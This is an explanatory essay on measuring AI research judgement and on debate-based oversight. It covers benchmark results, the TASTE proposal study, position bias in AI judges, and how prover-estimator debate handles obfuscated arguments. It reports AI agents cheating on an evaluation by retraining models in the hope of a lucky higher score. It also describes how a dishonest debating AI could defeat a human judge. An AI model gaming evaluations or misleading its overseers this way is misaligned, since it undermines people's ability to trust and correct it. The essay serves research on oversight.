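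The evaluator rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. This check was loose because each ability test was so small that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to count as significant. The models' scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet all ten passed. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by retraining the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance. None of the winning methods came from cheating.

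Models also seem to be getting good at choosing experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" now exceeds a human expert baseline.

### Where nobody can score the answer

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied the choice of what to work on by testing whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. A model wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

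The researchers' disagreements show how hard the task is. Before discussion, the preference implied by one researcher's scores matched another's 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, researchers' strongly confident judgements matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these judgements 77% of the time.

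The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of these pairs. Most others were close to 50%, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models, but the scores show no sign of the rapid progress the models have made elsewhere.

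Part of the weakness can be detected without human labels. A judge should prefer the same proposal whichever one comes first, but swapping the order changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models whose probabilities changed most also tended to agree least with the researchers. An overseer can run this check on any AI judge, but it wouldn't catch the other bias that Baig and colleagues found. Models also favoured proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, even though the instructions warned against it, and a judge can do that whichever proposal comes first.

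In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers and the models both had too little basis for their judgments. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote little and apparently couldn't search the web. More effort did help Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. Agreeing with researchers also isn't the same as being right, since a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

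Two other tests avoid some of these problems by comparing proposals with real research, and they find a similar gap. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what people published in 2026. The models chose the same topics as the researchers but rarely proposed the concrete approaches the researchers used. Experts who rated the work without knowing who wrote it put the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. Readers who judge proposals by how well they are written will therefore overrate the AI ones. Hall and Myers found that the newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but their research questions mostly were not.

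### Breaking a large judgement into small ones

If people can't judge a whole assessment, they may still be able to judge a well-chosen piece of it. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and they narrow the dispute until it depends on a claim the judge can check.

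Suppose one system claims that the 4,000 test conversations contain 12 lies, and the other claims 13. The judge doesn't have time to read all the conversations. Each system states how many lies are in the first half and how many are in the second. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and they split that half again. After at most twelve rounds they disagree about a single conversation, so the judge can settle the dispute about the whole collection by reading only that conversation. If one system has counted honestly throughout, the judge will side with it.

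This works because the honest side knows where the other went wrong, but sometimes it can't know. Suppose a number N is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A dishonest system claims that N is prime because no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it. It splits that range into a thousand smaller ones and claims that each contains no divisor. Exactly one of these thousand claims is false. A quick test shows that N isn't prime, so both systems know that one of the claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring N. If the honest side picks a claim to dispute, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

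A judge could run the quick test here, but many questions have no such test. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this difficulty in 2020 as the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. The judge can't reject an argument whenever the opponent claims it has a flaw but doesn't locate it, because a dishonest opponent could then defeat any long, correct argument by making the same claim.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed changing the roles. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability, not find a flaw. The prover then has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong. In the example, the estimator can give each of the thousand claims a 99.9% chance of being true, which is consistent with one being false. The prover doesn't know where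 the divisor is either, so it can't show which estimate to correct, and its argument fails.

The drawback is that some correct arguments fail too. If N were prime, all thousand claims would be true, but each estimate of 99.9% would be off by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the prover would struggle to show that the estimates were wrong. The method's guarantee therefore assumes that an honest prover can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. For a prime number, a short certificate would be such an argument. It's much less clear that the important arguments about AI safety have stable versions.

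Irving also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which identifies two further gaps in debate and similar methods. The first is that some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a different agent. Splitting up the problem helps only if those questions are easier than the original one, and nobody knows how often they are in alignment research. The second gap is in combining the answers. Debate usually breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if every step holds, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other. Ten debates about the ten papers could all correctly end at a probability of 0.55, and the judge would still have to work out that the same doubt applies to all ten.

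Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new methods on questions that experts can grade but the judges can't, and having one team hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find. They also propose replacing a huge collection with a few new studies that capture its lessons. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and the method would be scored on how well the agent did. This score would miss a false assumption that runs through the whole collection, because the new studies could repeat it and the agent could still predict every conclusion. But people would be more likely to notice the assumption in a few studies than in a huge collection.
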